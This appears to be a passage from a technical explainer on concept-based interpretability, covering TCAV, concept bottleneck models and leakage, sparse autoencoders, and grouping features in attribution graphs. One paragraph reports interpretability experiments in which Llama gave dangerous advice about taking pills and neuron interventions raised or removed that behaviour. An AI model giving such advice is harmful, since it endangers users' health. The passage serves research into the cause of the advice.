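Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. The researchers therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They used the method on two widely used image networks and confirmed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The method requires access to the network's internals, but no retraining and no concept labels on the training data.

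Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to hospital records in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. Their network used 70,770 features to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead in intensive-care patients. They defined concepts with simple rules instead of example photos. For the "antibiotics" concept, a stand-in for bacterial infection, they selected patients who had received any of 18 drugs. They gave each concept a comparison group of similar patients and recorded the network's activity over a period such as the 24 hours before the injury.

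Mincu and colleagues began with a deliberately circular concept, kidney injury itself, which raised the predictions as expected. Antibiotics also influenced the predictions, although the classifier could tell the two groups of patients apart only 61% to 65% of the time. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys, had a small and less clear effect. The patient's sex gave no significant vector, but they warn that this doesn't prove the network ignored sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong. The method gave the right answer on artificial data, where the researchers knew which of two concepts determined each outcome.

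Two methods that score single features agreed on only two of the 15 most important features, both kidney blood tests. One method ranked a warming blanket first. A doctor can do more with "infection" than with "warming blanket", but the researchers recommend using both concept and single-feature explanations, because a concept doesn't show which measurements were involved.

### How the examples define the concept

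TCAV defines a concept only by its examples, so anything else the examples have in common becomes part of the concept. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, as on a business suit. Kim and colleagues recommend sorting pictures this way to reveal bias in the examples.

A different set of examples can reverse the result. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to stripes and another to grass. Photos of striped fabric might give the vector (1, 0), while photos of striped animals on grassland might give (0.6, 0.8). If the network recognises zebras mainly by the grass, the gradient for a zebra photo might be (−1, 2). The concept "stripes" then has an effect of −1 with the first set and +1 with the second. The significance test would not detect this, because it changes the random images but keeps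 the same concept examples. A second set of examples from a different source would be a better check.

The comparison group matters just as much. Mincu and colleagues compared patients who had taken painkillers before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury but hadn't taken them. If the second group had healthy kidneys, the vector might have represented kidney injury rather than the drug. They also matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay and deaths in hospital, but acknowledge they could have missed other differences. The time window also affected the results, as classifiers trained only on the moment of injury did worse at other times than those trained on the preceding day.

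Users may also keep adjusting the examples until the concept they expect appears. Choosing the examples before looking at any scores would help prevent this. Amara, Samuel and König-Ries went further in *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification* and took their concepts from an ontology, a formal description of tomato diseases and their symptoms. For each disease, the ontology listed colours, leaf shapes and symptoms, and a program made 30 images of each. It produced plain patches in varying shades for colours, outlines for shapes and, for symptoms, grey patches cut from photos of diseased leaves.

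The network that Amara and colleagues explained recognised nine diseases and healthy leaves with 92% accuracy. For mosaic virus, the concept of yellow scored 0.97 and mosaic patches scored 0.9. The symptom of target spot had no significant effect, and 30% of the leaves that the network labelled as target spot had something else. For spider mite damage, none of the listed concepts contributed significantly, yet the network found 99% of the cases. Amara and colleagues suspect that it relied on some other regularity in the photos.

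That is a useful warning, but other explanations are possible. The researchers examined only one layer, and plain patches of colour look very different from leaves, so the vectors may have missed something the network uses. The high scores for symptoms are also partly circular, because the texture images came from leaves with the disease in question. An ontology can prevent a biased choice of concepts, but someone still has to check the images that represent them.

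### Letting the network supply the concepts

Another way to avoid choosing examples is to search the network for patterns and name them afterwards. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery* does this and, unlike TCAV, divides the whole prediction among the concepts it finds. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues improved an earlier version of the method, which divided images into a grid and often highlighted blocky areas that matched no real object. Their version uses a separate model to cut each image into meaningful pieces, such as a wheel or a patch of sky. It then runs the pieces through the network and groups those that produce similar activity.

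Each group then gets several directions in the network's activity instead of one, because a concept such as "wheel" may vary in more than one way. A remainder covers everything outside these directions. Suppose the last layer's activity is (3, 4, 2), the class weights are (1, 0.5, 2), and "wheel" covers the first two numbers. Wheel then contributes 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 and the remainder contributes 2 × 2 = 4, for a class score of 9. The remainder shows how much the concepts don't explain, which TCAV can't show.

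The method works on existing image networks and needs no concept labels. In tests, including studies with people, Grobrügge and colleagues found its explanations more precise and reliable than those of earlier methods. But the groups it discovers may not match categories that experts use, and someone has to name each group.

The coherence of such groups is also hard to measure. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five other image models that use automatically discovered concepts. By one measure, which relied on a language model's descriptions of the images, the concepts mixed several meanings. By another, which compared the images visually, most had a single meaning. The researchers favour the second measure, which they designed, because it agrees with earlier user studies. Even so, the regions behind one concept often differed considerably from image to image. Researchers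 have similar difficulties when they use sparse autoencoders to find features in language models.

### Training a model to use concepts

All the methods that look inside an existing network can fail if the network never learned the concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by training a model in two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, estimates the concepts ĉ from an input x, such as a knee X-ray. The second stage, f, predicts the outcome ŷ from those estimates alone, which is why the design is called a *concept bottleneck model*. It replaces the existing model, and its training images need concept labels as well as outcomes.

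An expert who disagrees with an estimated concept can correct it and see a new prediction. Suppose the second stage calculates arthritis severity as 2 × joint narrowing + 1 × bone spur, and the first stage estimates these concepts as 0.5 and 0.9, giving a severity of 1.9. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes 0.9 to 0, the severity falls to 1. TCAV doesn't allow this kind of correction, because the network it explains has no single number for "bone spur" that a user could change.

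Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training the two stages. They can be trained separately, with the second learning from the true concepts. The second can instead learn from the first stage's estimates. Or both can learn together by minimising

total error = outcome error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The researchers used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 bird photos with 112. On the X-rays, which doctors had graded from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it misidentified 19.9% of the photos, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers moved the birds to unfamiliar backgrounds, the concept models misidentified about 48% to 50% of them, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

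Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These simulated corrections came from the recorded labels, so a real radiologist, who sometimes makes mistakes, would probably help less. Corrections helped separately trained models the most. With a very low λ, they made the knee predictions slightly worse.

The main objection is the cost of labelling. Koh and colleagues reply that doctors often examine the images anyway, and that using concepts can reduce the amount of data needed. On the X-rays, a concept model trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network.

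"Concept Bottleneck Models" also reports a weakness of TCAV and similar methods, which is that reading concepts from an ordinary network was less accurate than using a model trained with them. The typical error for the knee concepts was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the concept models, and the error rate for birds was 9% instead of 3%. This is a good reason to train with concepts from the start. But Kim and colleagues had already noted that replacing a model that works well can be expensive, and a hospital that already uses a network needs to understand that network, including which concepts it never learned.

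### How information leaks through a concept

A concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the first stage of a knee model estimates the probability of a bone spur as 0.61 for one patient and 0.64 for another, and both patients do have one. During training, this stage learned to give slightly higher values to X-rays from a hospital that treats severe cases. The second stage learned to predict mild arthritis for values between 0.5 and 0.62, and severe arthritis above that. The explanation lists "bone spur" for both patients, although the difference between their predictions comes from the hospital.

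This is *concept leakage*, and it can make an expert's correction harmful. If a radiologist confirms the first patient's bone spur by changing 0.61 to 1, the prediction changes from mild to severe, even though the radiologist only agreed with the model.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model may learn to encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped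 to identify men.

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a concept's estimated value reveals about the outcome than its true value does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. Suppose every patient in a group has a bone spur and half have severe arthritis. The true concept is the same for everyone, so it gives no information about severity. If the model estimates the concept as 0.64 for all the severe cases and 0.61 for all the mild ones, the estimate fully determines severity, and the leakage is 1. Rounding both values to "present" reduces the leakage to 0. A second measure shows how much information each concept gives about the others.

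Concept accuracy can't detect leakage. In one experiment with images of simple 3D shapes, two models both had 100.0% concept accuracy and 100.0% task accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the estimated concepts with the true ones, one model was as accurate as a second stage trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A model that gets worse when given the true concepts must have leakage, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that improves may have some too.

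Leakage was usually higher when the concepts didn't cover everything relevant to the task, when λ was low, or when the second stage was too simple. It was also higher when the concept values could express more than the yes-or-no labels. *Concept embedding models* take this furthest by passing a list of numbers for each concept to the second stage. They often predict better, but earlier experiments found that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts made almost no difference to their accuracy, which evidently didn't depend mainly on the named concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly argues that they can be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models.

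Newer measurements agree. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a design that treats concepts as uncertain. A fourth design scored only 0.002, because it predicted the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. Each figure comes from one training run. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on which classifier they used to calculate it, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

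### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train the stages separately and pass only yes-or-no values to the second. In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues reported almost no leakage in models with yes-or-no concepts, and more in models with graded ones. The cost in accuracy varied enormously:

| Images | Ordinary network | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
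| Birds | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Objects and animals (PartImageNet) | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |
| Everyday objects (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |

PartImageNet, in the middle row, has 40 concepts for 158 classes, which is insufficient: even a model that received the true yes-or-no values was right only about 12% of the time. The graded models reached over 70% with the same concepts, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that the concept names don't describe. The leakage score is calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when the second stage combines several values.

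This drop comes mostly from having too few concepts, rather than from the rounding itself. Parisini and colleagues recommend testing the list of concepts before building the full model, by training simple and complex models to predict the outcome from the true concepts. If none does well, the developer needs more concepts, and if there are no more to add, the task may not suit this kind of model. If only the complex ones do well, a simple second stage will encourage leakage. A higher λ also reduces leakage up to a point, but it didn't eliminate it in their tests, and very high values made the outcome harder to learn.

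Some developers instead add a side channel, which lets the second stage use information directly from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts side channels as a form of leakage too, but they put the extra information in a known place, where a developer could measure it and give it its own bar. However, correcting "bone spur" may have little effect, because the side channel can carry the same information. The model may even come to rely on the channel so much that the concepts barely affect its output.

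Even a concept without leakage may be predicted from the wrong part of the image. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for each concept lay within the correct region. On the bird photos, the models averaged between 22% and 68%, depending on the model and the method used to locate the evidence. On Pascal-Part, where many parts are small, no model averaged more than 10% with any method. The researchers also tested the models on artificial bird images in which one attribute had been swapped for another, and the models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time.

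One likely reason is that the models memorise which attributes go with each species. Koh and colleagues' bird labels make this easy, because they assign the same attributes to every bird of a species. A network can then predict "black wings" by recognising a crow, without using the wings. This shortcut is less available with the knee X-rays, because radiologists assessed the concepts in each image separately.

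## Grouping the internal features of language models

A concept bottleneck model has a number labeled "bone spur" that a radiologist can look up. The internal parts of a language model have no such labels, so researchers must find units they can describe before they can group them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated subjects. A common explanation is that the model stores more features than there are numbers in the list by giving each feature its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list.

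A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time one of Anthropic's commercial models. The autoencoder works in two steps:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

The first step takes the layer's activity x and calculates how strongly each feature i is present, using learned weights wᵢ and a learned threshold bᵢ. The second step rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

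|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time.

Suppose a layer's activity is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions: "Texas" (1, 0), "city" (0, 1) and "Dallas" (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly as 3 × Texas + 4 × city, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × Dallas, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second version because its penalty is lower.

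Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder had only seen the language model's activity on text. But the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

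The result resembles a code book far longer than the ICD, with no titles. Researchers write the titles afterwards, by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. (Concept activation vectors work the other way round, from examples of a named concept to a direction.)

### Attribution graphs and the Dallas question

Knowing which features a model has doesn't yet explain how it reaches an answer. Researchers often use the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so researchers want to know whether the model uses the concept of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

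An *attribution graph* has a node for each token in the prompt, each influential feature and each likely next token. Its arrows estimate how much one node contributed to another, usually as

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one

If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and each unit of that activity raises a "Texas" feature by 1.5, the arrow between them has a weight of 3. Many graphs use features from *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activity.

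The graph is an approximation that holds only near this prompt. Many versions also freeze attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens it uses. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines another weakness in graphs built with autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features and set the rest to zero. For example, if an autoencoder keeps two features and the top three scores are 5, 4 and 3.8, an intervention that lowers the second score by 0.5 switches that feature off and the third one on. But a graph of the active features has no node for the third. The paper finds that graphs predict the results of interventions far better if the researcher keeps the predicted changes to inactive features and selects the strongest features again.

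Graphs are also large. Birardi and Paulo (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that the graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, typically has 600 to 5,000 features. Their graph for the Dallas question had 1,182. Fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

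Researchers simplify the graph by merging features with similar roles into *supernodes*. A "Texas" supernode might contain features for the state's name, cities and counties. The main path is then Dallas → Texas → Austin. Annotators usually keep "Texas" separate from "say Texas". The first is active on text about the state, while the second is active just before the word and makes the model more likely to write it. Merging them would obscure the difference between features that represent a topic and features that promote a word.

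### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues automated the job in the most direct way, by asking a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do it. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then groups the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three likeliest next tokens, and proposes named groups. It can leave features ungrouped.
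2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and rarely adds a group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

The researchers compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs, using two scores. For both, a language model first writes a short description of a supernode from the descriptions of its features. In *feature detection*, a language model gets this description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one feature that belongs to the supernode. In *text detection*, it gets the supernode description and ten texts, and must pick the five that activate features in the supernode.

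| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The language model scores much better than people on feature detection and equally well on text detection. Text detection is probably the fairer comparison, because it uses the original texts. Feature detection tests whether the feature descriptions in a group fit together, and the language model formed its groups from those same descriptions. People can also use a feature's position in the graph and its connections, which the descriptions don't contain.

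The 93.4% figure warrants similar caution because the wrong options in each question come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. Once the annotator has grouped everything relevant, the remaining features are mostly noise and easy to reject as answers.

A harder test used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the right features were in the graph but not in a group, and in one they were missing from the graph. GPT-5 mini could see the question and the likely answers, so it might have guessed that "Texas" should be a group, although it was instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions. Patel and colleagues therefore changed the groups' activity. Setting an intermediate group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the correct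 answer, and doubling it raised the probability, whether the model's original answer was right or wrong.

Because annotation takes so little effort, researchers can also use it to look for surprises. The team annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, and read the top ten, two of which were interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Groups about rivers were active although the text never mentions water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

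### Grouping features by where they are active

A written description of a feature loses detail, so Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare features by their activity. For each feature, they find the tokens in a body of text that activate it most, and weight each token by its share of that activity. They represent each token by the language model's internal state at every layer, which makes features from different layers comparable.

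The distance between two features is then a *Wasserstein distance*. Imagine each feature as piles of sand, one pile per token, with heights equal to the weights. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other:

D(i, j) = min over π of Σₚ Σ_q π(p, q) · c(p, q)

Here p runs over feature i's tokens and q over feature j's. The distance between the model's internal states on those two tokens is c(p, q), and the amount of weight moved from p to q is π(p, q). The plan π must use up all of feature i's weights and reproduce feature j's exactly.

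For example, suppose two features are both active on a passage about Texas cities and a passage about Texas courts, which are 4 units apart. The first feature's weights on these passages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the second's are 0.5 and 0.5. Turning the first set of weights into the second requires moving at least 0.25 from the cities passage to the courts passage, so the distance between the features is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If both features had the same weights, the distance would be 0. Multiplying all of a feature's activity by ten doesn't change the distance, because each weight is a share of the feature's total activity.

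A clustering program then forms supernodes with small distances inside them. To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption for half of a group's features and then try to pick out the other half from a mixture. The table shows the percentage it got right, averaged over 200 graphs for each setting:

| Basis for grouping | Gemma-2-2B, 50 features | GPT-2, 50 features | Gemma-2-2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
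|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 60.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 73.7 |
| Straight-line distance between directions | 54.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Angle between directions | 51.9 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| A language model's choice | 58.2 | 65.4 | – | – |

The new method scores at or near the top everywhere, but it never leads the best alternative by more than about two points, and the margins of error are often about that large. Its practical advantage is on large graphs. The 200-feature graphs were too long for the language model that did the grouping in the bottom row, though Patel and colleagues avoid this limit by working in batches.

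Cao and colleagues also proved that, given enough data, a feature will end up in the right group if it is clearly closer to that group's centre than to any other. They suggest leaving features near a boundary ungrouped, which makes sense for hospital codes too.

For the Dallas question, the method found supernodes much like those made by humans, including one for Texas, but it also found groups for government and US courts, which texts about state capitals often mention. Features can therefore be close by this measure because they appear in similar texts, even if they play different roles in answering the question.

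### Grouping by effect

Two features can be active on the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account when grouping *neurons*, the units already present in the language model. It gives each neuron a profile of how much each word in the prompt contributed to its activity and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. The procedure would also work for features from a second network.

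For each prompt, ADAG calculates how similar two neurons' input profiles are (A) and how similar their output profiles are (C). It replaces negative values with 0 and combines the two as

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

With A = 0.9 and C = 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the neurons have opposite effects, C is 0, and so is the similarity. ADAG averages these values over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons. When it formed 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs when ordinary K-means clustering was applied to the same profiles.

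Arora and colleagues tested the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". Most of the other groups had little effect.

ADAG also writes its own labels. In a test on eight groups that people had made, a language model's descriptions were better than an expert's at predicting which answers a group made more likely, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65, and equally good at predicting which words activated the group. The test gave the language model an advantage, because it had 20 attempts at each description and kept the best, but 20 attempts cost very little.

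The most practical experiment used a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of trials. When the researchers switched off 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills", the rate rose to 88%, which suggests that this group normally steered the model towards safe advice. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%. Grouping the neurons showed that an insult mattered as much as the subject of the question, which would have been hard to see in a list of thousands of neurons.

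### Grouping by responses to related prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method, *probe prompting*, uses fixed rules. A language model writes four or five variations on the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and a program records where each feature is most active. One feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". In the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

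The rules sort features into four roles. Some respond to one word, some to a family of related words, and some to a relationship across the whole sentence. The rest promote a word that is about to appear. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace any assignment back to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model makes the assignments.

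In the Dallas graph, automatic grouping put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a published human version put 21 into five. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the automatic groups, compared with 30% for the human ones. Both diagrams leave out roughly half of the influence or more, so a node for "everything else" would be useful here too.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for Texas, to see whether the model would then answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Amplifying the 100 most influential features without regard to groups worked for six. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human groups, it never worked. But the human version amplified an average of only four features at a time, compared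 with about 97 for the automatic one.

The swap worked 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and only 18.9% for painters. These figures reflect the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths, but random features put through a similar search never worked more than 7.6% of the time.

In three of the experiment's four subjects, suppressing and amplifying random features made the original answer less likely than using the labelled groups did, but it didn't produce the intended new answer. A fall in the correct answer after switching off a group is therefore weak evidence for the group's label, because almost any damage can cause one. Patel and colleagues' test also showed that doubling a group made the right answer more likely, which is more convincing evidence.

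### Labels that sound right and miss the function

Groupings that look sensible can fail badly on arithmetic. Earlier research found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one that adds single digits exactly and one that estimates the total. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 supernodes, or groups of features. A language model judged that only 12 of them named any step of the calculation. One supernode for 60 + 90, for example, was called "digits and currency". About 65% of the supernodes named tokens in the text, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% were some version of "say a number".

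These groups still scored 87% on feature detection. The researchers conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a group can be coherent without revealing anything about how the model works. The same objection applies to most of the table comparing human and automatic groups.

The problem probably starts with the descriptions. A feature that is active when the first number ends in 5 will be active on many web pages that contain a 5, so a reader of those pages will call it "digit 5". Its role becomes visible only if someone measures its activity on a grid of sums. Cao and colleagues did this for all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers and showed the patterns to volunteers, who preferred the Wasserstein matches to the other methods' matches by a wide margin. However, this test matched single features, so it doesn't show that the resulting supernodes would explain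 addition.

In ADAG's results, one group of 51 neurons was labelled "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off ended the dangerous advice about pills completely. The group was active mainly on the last token before the reply, and Arora and colleagues think its function was to follow instructions in general. Despite the label, then, the model may not have produced the advice as a reminder to take medicine.

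A label can also be too broad. In one of Birardi and Paulo's swaps, amplifying the "Kansas" groups made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The features seemed to represent Kansas cities in general, so the label was correct but misleading to anyone who expected the groups to produce the capital.

### Features that split and absorb each other

Some problems arise earlier, when the autoencoder divides the model's activity into features. *Feature splitting* happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A small autoencoder might have one feature for Texas, and a larger one separate features for Texas cities, Texas politics and Texas sport. Each is easy to interpret, but the number of "Texas" features depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. Supernodes are a good remedy because merging the narrow features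 restores the broad one.

*Feature absorption* is harder to repair. It happens when a specific feature includes part of what a general feature should represent, so the general feature is inactive in cases where it should be active. In the example at the start of this section, the activity (3, 4) contained 3 units of "Texas", but the autoencoder left "Texas" at zero because using "Dallas" alone had a lower penalty. A researcher who saw only the active features would conclude that the model hadn't represented Texas, even though that information was inside the "Dallas" feature.

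Merging features can't fix this, because the two meanings share one feature. If the annotator puts that feature in the "Dallas" supernode, the "Texas" supernode looks weaker than it is, and switching it off leaves some of the information about Texas in place. If the annotator puts the feature in both, the supernodes overlap, as hypertension and heart failure did when they shared a diagnosis code.

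In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure such mismatches. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The mismatch is the share of all inputs that belong to one set but not the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are about Texas, and a feature activates on 80 of these and 40 others. It misses 20 and wrongly includes 40, so the mismatch is 6%.

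This also shows why it can be possible to find the units for a concept but not to give each unit a single-concept name. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, three units are active on every picture of a tiger, so a search for "tiger" finds all three. But one of them is also active on cars, so someone starting from that unit would have to call it "tiger or car". Zhang and colleagues also prove that some concepts can't be separated from related ones, no matter how many units of a common type the autoencoder has. Concepts inside broader concepts are especially difficult to separate, which is a problem for recovering a medical hierarchy.

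### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons mixed too many meanings to interpret. In 2026, some researchers questioned this. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that explanations that use neurons can be about as short as those that use autoencoder features. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that neurons which seem to mix several meanings often detect a single coherent pattern. On this view, a neuron may seem to mix meanings only because people have no word for what it detects.

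Neurons have clear advantages over autoencoder features as the units to group. They are part of the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary size to choose. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start may also produce somewhat different features.

A short list of neurons can still be hard to read. Patel and colleagues applied their method to transcoder features and to neurons on the 100 questions about capitals. It put 60.2% of the transcoder features into supernodes, but only 21.6% of the neurons. For the question about Burlington, only the transcoder version had a group for Vermont.

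The method of description may be partly responsible. It relies on texts that activate a neuron, and Arora and colleagues found that beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain why a neuron is active. ADAG, which traces influence from the whole prompt, did find a "Dallas Texas" group among the neurons of a larger model. Comparing both units with both methods on the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves, but nobody has done this yet.

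### Whose concepts are these?

"Texas" is a category that people already use, with an agreed list of places that belong to it. "Say Austin" and "capital city first token" are not. Researchers invented them to describe steps in a language model, and they have no counterpart in geography. The methods also differ in where their names come from:

| Method | Evidence for grouping | Source of the names |
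|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Descriptions of activating texts | A language model, following written rules |
| Cao and colleagues | Internal states on the most activating tokens | Captions written afterwards |
| ADAG | Influence of the prompt and effect on answers | A language model's summary |
| Probe prompting | Activity on related prompts | The word that best matches the activity |

None of them starts from a list that experts already had. Patel and colleagues tell the annotator to prefer everyday words to jargon and to use no more than five words. Their rules for the first pass forbid groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". That keeps clutter out of the Dallas graph. But another of the 15 test prompts was "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". The interesting step there is recognising the plural subject, which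 a strict reading of the rules would discard.

Names can also change while the groups stay the same. The ADAG paper calls its fourth group for the capitals questions "not western southern capitals" in one place and "not Arkansas Wisconsin" in another. Both names may fit the neurons, but a reader would take them for different findings. Hospital categories change too, but each revision has an official list of codes that anyone can check.

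Developers in a field with established categories could try to combine the two approaches. For a medical chatbot, they could give the annotator a list of diseases, such as the phecodes, and require each group to be named after a disease on the list or left unnamed. They could then amplify the "kidney disease" group and check whether the chatbot's answers change as a doctor would expect, amplifying random features as a control. If a group strongly affects the answers but no disease on the list fits, a plain description of when the group is active is better than the nearest medical term.

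## How grouping hides or shifts contributions

A concept's bar can mislead even when the concept has a sensible name and contains the right features. Most of these errors come from simple arithmetic, so a developer can usually detect them using the feature scores they already have.

### Cancellation

In the invented risk score, heart failure adds 5 points and the heart drug subtracts 4. A patient who has heart failure and takes the drug but has no kidney disease scores 1, and a chart with a single bar for the heart shows "heart +1". Another patient might get the same bar from a mild finding worth 1 point. The two charts look identical, although the first patient has a serious disease and takes a drug that almost offsets it in the score.

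*Cancellation* is this loss of information when positive and negative contributions inside one concept offset each other. A simple check compares the net contribution with the gross one:

net-to-gross ratio = |Σ φᵢ| / Σ |φᵢ|

For this patient's heart features, the ratio of the net contribution's size to the gross total is |5 − 4| / (5 + 4) = 1/9, or about 0.11. A ratio of 1 means that all the features push the prediction in the same direction, and a ratio near 0 means that they almost cancel. When the ratio is low, the chart can show "+5 and −4" instead of "+1". The gross total matters too, because contributions of +0.05 and −0.04 have the same ratio but are too small to be worth showing.

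Group Shapley values don't solve the problem. The score rises by 1 when both heart features are included together, so their group value is 1. This correctly measures their combined effect but can't show that each feature mattered a great deal.

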